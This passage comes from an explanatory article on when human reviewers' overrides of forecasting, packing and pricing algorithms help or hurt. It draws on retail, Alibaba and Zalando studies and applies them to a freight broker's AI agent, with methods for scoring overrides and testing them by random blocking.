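The retailer's planners did worse than chance when they made small increases. The manufacturers' increases were less harmful than the averages suggest. Their median error fell from 20.2% to 17.6%, so some extreme overestimates must have raised the average.

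The researchers suggest that planners make a large change only when they trust their information, such as news of a promotion, and hedge with a smaller one when they don't. That would explain why the size of a change matters. Even so, a freight company shouldn't accept every large override, because about a third of the increases were in the right direction but too big.

In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) later pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Planners often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. Their changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, and cuts again did better than increases, especially large cuts. Private information explains the results for new car parts well, but it poorly describes what planners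 do every week.

### Knowing more than the software isn't enough

A person can have useful information and still make the forecast worse. Kesavan and colleagues show why. Let *s* be the software's error, the forecast minus the actual demand, and let *a* be the person's change to the forecast. The error afterward is *s* + *a*, and its variance (how widely it spreads around its average) is

Var(*s* + *a*) = Var(*s*) + Var(*a*) + 2 × Cov(*s*, *a*).

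The covariance, Cov(*s*, *a*), is negative if the person tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The changes reduce the variance only if

Cov(*s*, *a*) < −½ × Var(*a*).

In the 2025 trial, Var(*a*) was about 2,361 and the covariance was about −2,065, well below the threshold of −1,181. If the covariance had been −1,000, the merchants would still have known something useful, but their changes would have added more noise than they removed.

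The same thing can happen in a freight office. Suppose the software's forecast is always off by 10 truckloads, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and a planner changes each forecast by 12. The error becomes 2 truckloads if the planner adjusts in the right direction and 22 if not. The planner has to be right 60% of the time to match the software's average error.

People also tend to give their own opinion the same weight whether or not they have grounds for it. The special issue's introduction describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people averaged their own prediction with the algorithm's, using roughly constant weights. Suppose an agent predicts that a truck will cost $830. A reviewer who vaguely feels that $930 is closer enters the midpoint, $880, which is probably a mistake. Another reviewer, who has just heard that a bridge closure has pushed the price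 to $1,230, also enters the midpoint, $1,030, which is $200 too low. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. A freight screen could do this in one line, such as "Based on the customer's email and last week's truck prices; no phone calls or road closures."

Reviewers don't always need private information. In a loan trial by Wang and colleagues, described in the introduction, people added more value when they treated contradictions in the algorithm's output as a reason to overrule it. This probably matters more for language models than for forecasting software. If a customer wrote "frozen" in an email and the agent priced an ordinary truck, the reviewer only has to read the email to catch the mistake.

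Some overrides reflect someone's preferences rather than knowledge. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* (2024) reports on managers who could overrule software that recommended products for stores to stock. Only 7% of their overrides for company-owned stores were decisions to stock less, compared with 37% for independent stores, whose owners preferred to stock less. The overrides for independent stores were worse, because the missing products would often have sold. An account manager who cuts a freight price after a customer complains may be making the same mistake.

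Staff may also overreact to an agent's errors. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and an analysis of about 575,000 observations from a retailer switching from a traditional forecasting model to an AI one. Managers made larger changes to forecasts after a system they knew was AI performed poorly than after an ordinary model performed equally poorly. They made smaller changes as a system improved. The summary gives no figures on whether the changes helped, but the researchers advise planners to step in only when they know of a special event, such as a supplier's strike.

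*Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) reports a trial at a convenience-store chain in which managers often ordered popular items before the software recommended it, or ordered more than it recommended. In interviews, they said they expected demand that the software hadn't yet detected. Service levels rose by 2.9% without extra stock, and managers spent 36.5% less time on ordering. However, the trial compared stores that had the software with stores that didn't, so it couldn't separate the effect of the managers' changes from that of the software. The stores might have done as well, or better, if the managers had followed the recommendations unchanged.

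### When packers choose a bigger box

An override can also mean that the recommendation was too hard to follow. Warehouse software at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, tells packers which box to use and how to arrange the items. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that packers departed from these instructions on 5.8% of packages, and that doing so slowed them down. The journal accepted the paper in July 2020, so the trial is at least six years old.

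The researchers describe two kinds of deviation from packing instructions. In an information deviation, the packer knows something that leads to a better solution, such as that a coat will fold smaller than its listed size. In a complexity deviation, the packer can't or won't follow the instructions exactly, for instance because the items fit only in one awkward arrangement.

Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, then changed the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. For the targeted packages, the new algorithm cut the share that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%. That saves less than three seconds on a package that takes a minute to pack, so the new algorithm is worth using only in a very busy warehouse.

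Freight companies can apply this idea without using the model. If dispatchers keep moving an agent's pickup bookings later, drivers may be unable to reach the warehouse by the booked times. In that case, the company should change how the agent chooses times. Telling dispatchers to accept the bookings would lower the override rate but make more trucks late.

### Scoring an override against the outcome

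Any company can test whether its reviewers' changes help. For each override, it records the recommendation, the person's decision, the reason and the outcome. It then subtracts the result that the unchanged recommendation would have produced from the result of the person's decision. For a forecast, the gain in accuracy is

|recommendation − actual| − |final forecast − actual|.

If an agent forecasts 40 truckloads, a planner changes this to 50 and 47 arrive, the error falls from 7 to 3 and the override scores 4. If the planner changes 40 to 42 and 39 arrive, the error rises from 1 to 3 and the override scores −2. A single score means little, but averages by person, size of change and stated reason will show which overrides are worth making. The override form should include a field for what the reviewer knew that the agent didn't, because overrides explained by "customer says the factory is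 about to stop" will probably score very differently from those explained by "seemed low".

Judging an override requires comparing it with the software's forecast for the same product. In Fildes and colleagues' working paper, the software's forecasts that the retailer's planners lowered had an average error of 40.9% before the change and 28.5% after it, so the planners had picked out forecasts that were too high and improved them. The forecasts they left alone had an average error of 19.3%, and comparing the lowered forecasts with those would wrongly suggest that the planners had done harm.

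A very simple forecast is also worth scoring, because the software and the planners may both be forecasting poorly. Assuming that the retailer's sales would be the same as the week before would have been more accurate, on average, than either of the two forecasts the company had been arguing over.

Where possible, the score should be in money. The 2025 car-parts trial found that more accurate forecasts don't necessarily bring more profit. An error of five truckloads costs much more in the week before Christmas than when trucks are plentiful.

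A customs firm can score changed tariff codes in much the same way, by having a second broker check them blind, as described earlier for unflagged entries. The firm doesn't have to file the worse code to learn which one is better.

### Why some overrides have to be blocked at random

Freight quotes are harder to score, because the customer sees only one price. If a manager raises a quote from $1,000 to $1,100 and the customer accepts, the broker never learns whether the customer would have accepted $1,000. The broker could compare the quotes that managers changed with the ones they left alone, but managers don't choose at random which quotes to change.

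Suppose a truck costs $830 and the agent always quotes $1,000. If 30% of ordinary customers accept, the average profit is $51 per quote. Managers raise the price to $1,100 for customers who have said on the phone that their load is urgent. Half of these customers accept, but 60% would have accepted $1,000. Managers also cut the price to $900 for hesitant customers. Of these, 40% accept, and only 10% would have accepted $1,000.

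| | Urgent loads, price raised | Hesitant customers, price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per changed quote | $135 | $28 |
| Difference from quotes left alone ($51) | +$84 | −$23 |
| Profit if the agent's price had stood | $102 | $17 |
| True effect of the override | +$33 | +$11 |

The broker's records contain only the first two rows. From those rows alone, the price increases look two and a half times as valuable as they are, and the price cuts look like a mistake even though they earn money. The managers' overrides were worthwhile because they used information from a phone call. That call isn't in the data, so adjusting for the route or the customer's size wouldn't make the comparison fair.

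Random assignment removes the bias. Managers propose price changes as usual, but software sends the agent's original price on a randomly chosen share of those quotes. The customers who receive the agent's price and those who receive the manager's price then include the same mix of urgent and hesitant buyers, apart from chance differences.

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two trials like this at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer where algorithms set discounts and managers could order deeper ones. The first trial lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products for which the company's software predicted that managers' changes would do relatively badly. Blocking those changes raised profit by 237%. The percentage is probably so large because the products were earning very little. Based on this trial alone, the company might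 have banned all overrides.

The second trial covered about 650,000 products over 13 days and blocked every kind of change. It found no significant effect on profit overall, but blocking the changes that the software rated in the better half reduced profit. Zalando could therefore use the same prediction to block only the worst overrides. Thirteen days is a short time to measure profit in fashion, though, because a dress that doesn't sell at a higher price may need a deeper discount later.

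The researchers in the Zalando trials kept similar products in the same group because shoppers might switch between them. A freight broker should likewise assign each customer to a single group, so that nobody gets the manager's price one day and the agent's the next. In the first trial, the managers also didn't know that some of their changes were being blocked. This would suit freight too, because a manager who knew might exaggerate each change or stop making them.

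The test needn't be expensive. If the broker blocks one in ten of the increases for urgent loads, it needs about 650 proposed increases for an 80% chance of detecting the $33 effect. About 65 quotes would then go out at the agent's price, losing the broker roughly $2,100 in profit. Assigning whole customers instead of individual quotes would require somewhat more proposed increases, because one customer's quotes tend to be similar.

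Blocking reviewers' changes to quotes measures only the effect of those changes. To measure the effect of the whole review step, including delays and staff time, the broker has to let some quotes skip review, much as the car-parts retailer followed its software in 15% of stores.

Amazon managers also kept overriding software that recommends how to staff warehouses, partly because they feared being left with too few people, according to a Business Insider report cited in BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*. An internal Amazon document, described in *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家, makes the case that the company can't measure the algorithm's accuracy unless it enforces the recommendations. Amazon disputes the Business Insider report's premise and says it is testing the software at a few US sites, where managers still make the final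 decision.

The document is right that nobody can judge a recommendation that managers never follow. But if Amazon enforced every recommendation, nobody could judge the value of the managers' knowledge either. Amazon could instead enforce the software's plan on a randomly chosen tenth of shifts, with a minimum number of staff for safety, and compare those shifts with the rest.

For some decisions, random blocking is wrong and planted errors are the better test. If a reviewer rejects a trucking company because its drivers have been working illegal hours, no experiment justifies sending the load with that company anyway. An importer also may not file a tariff code that its customs broker believes is wrong. Serious crashes are so rare that a freight broker would wait years for enough outcomes to judge how well it vets trucking companies.
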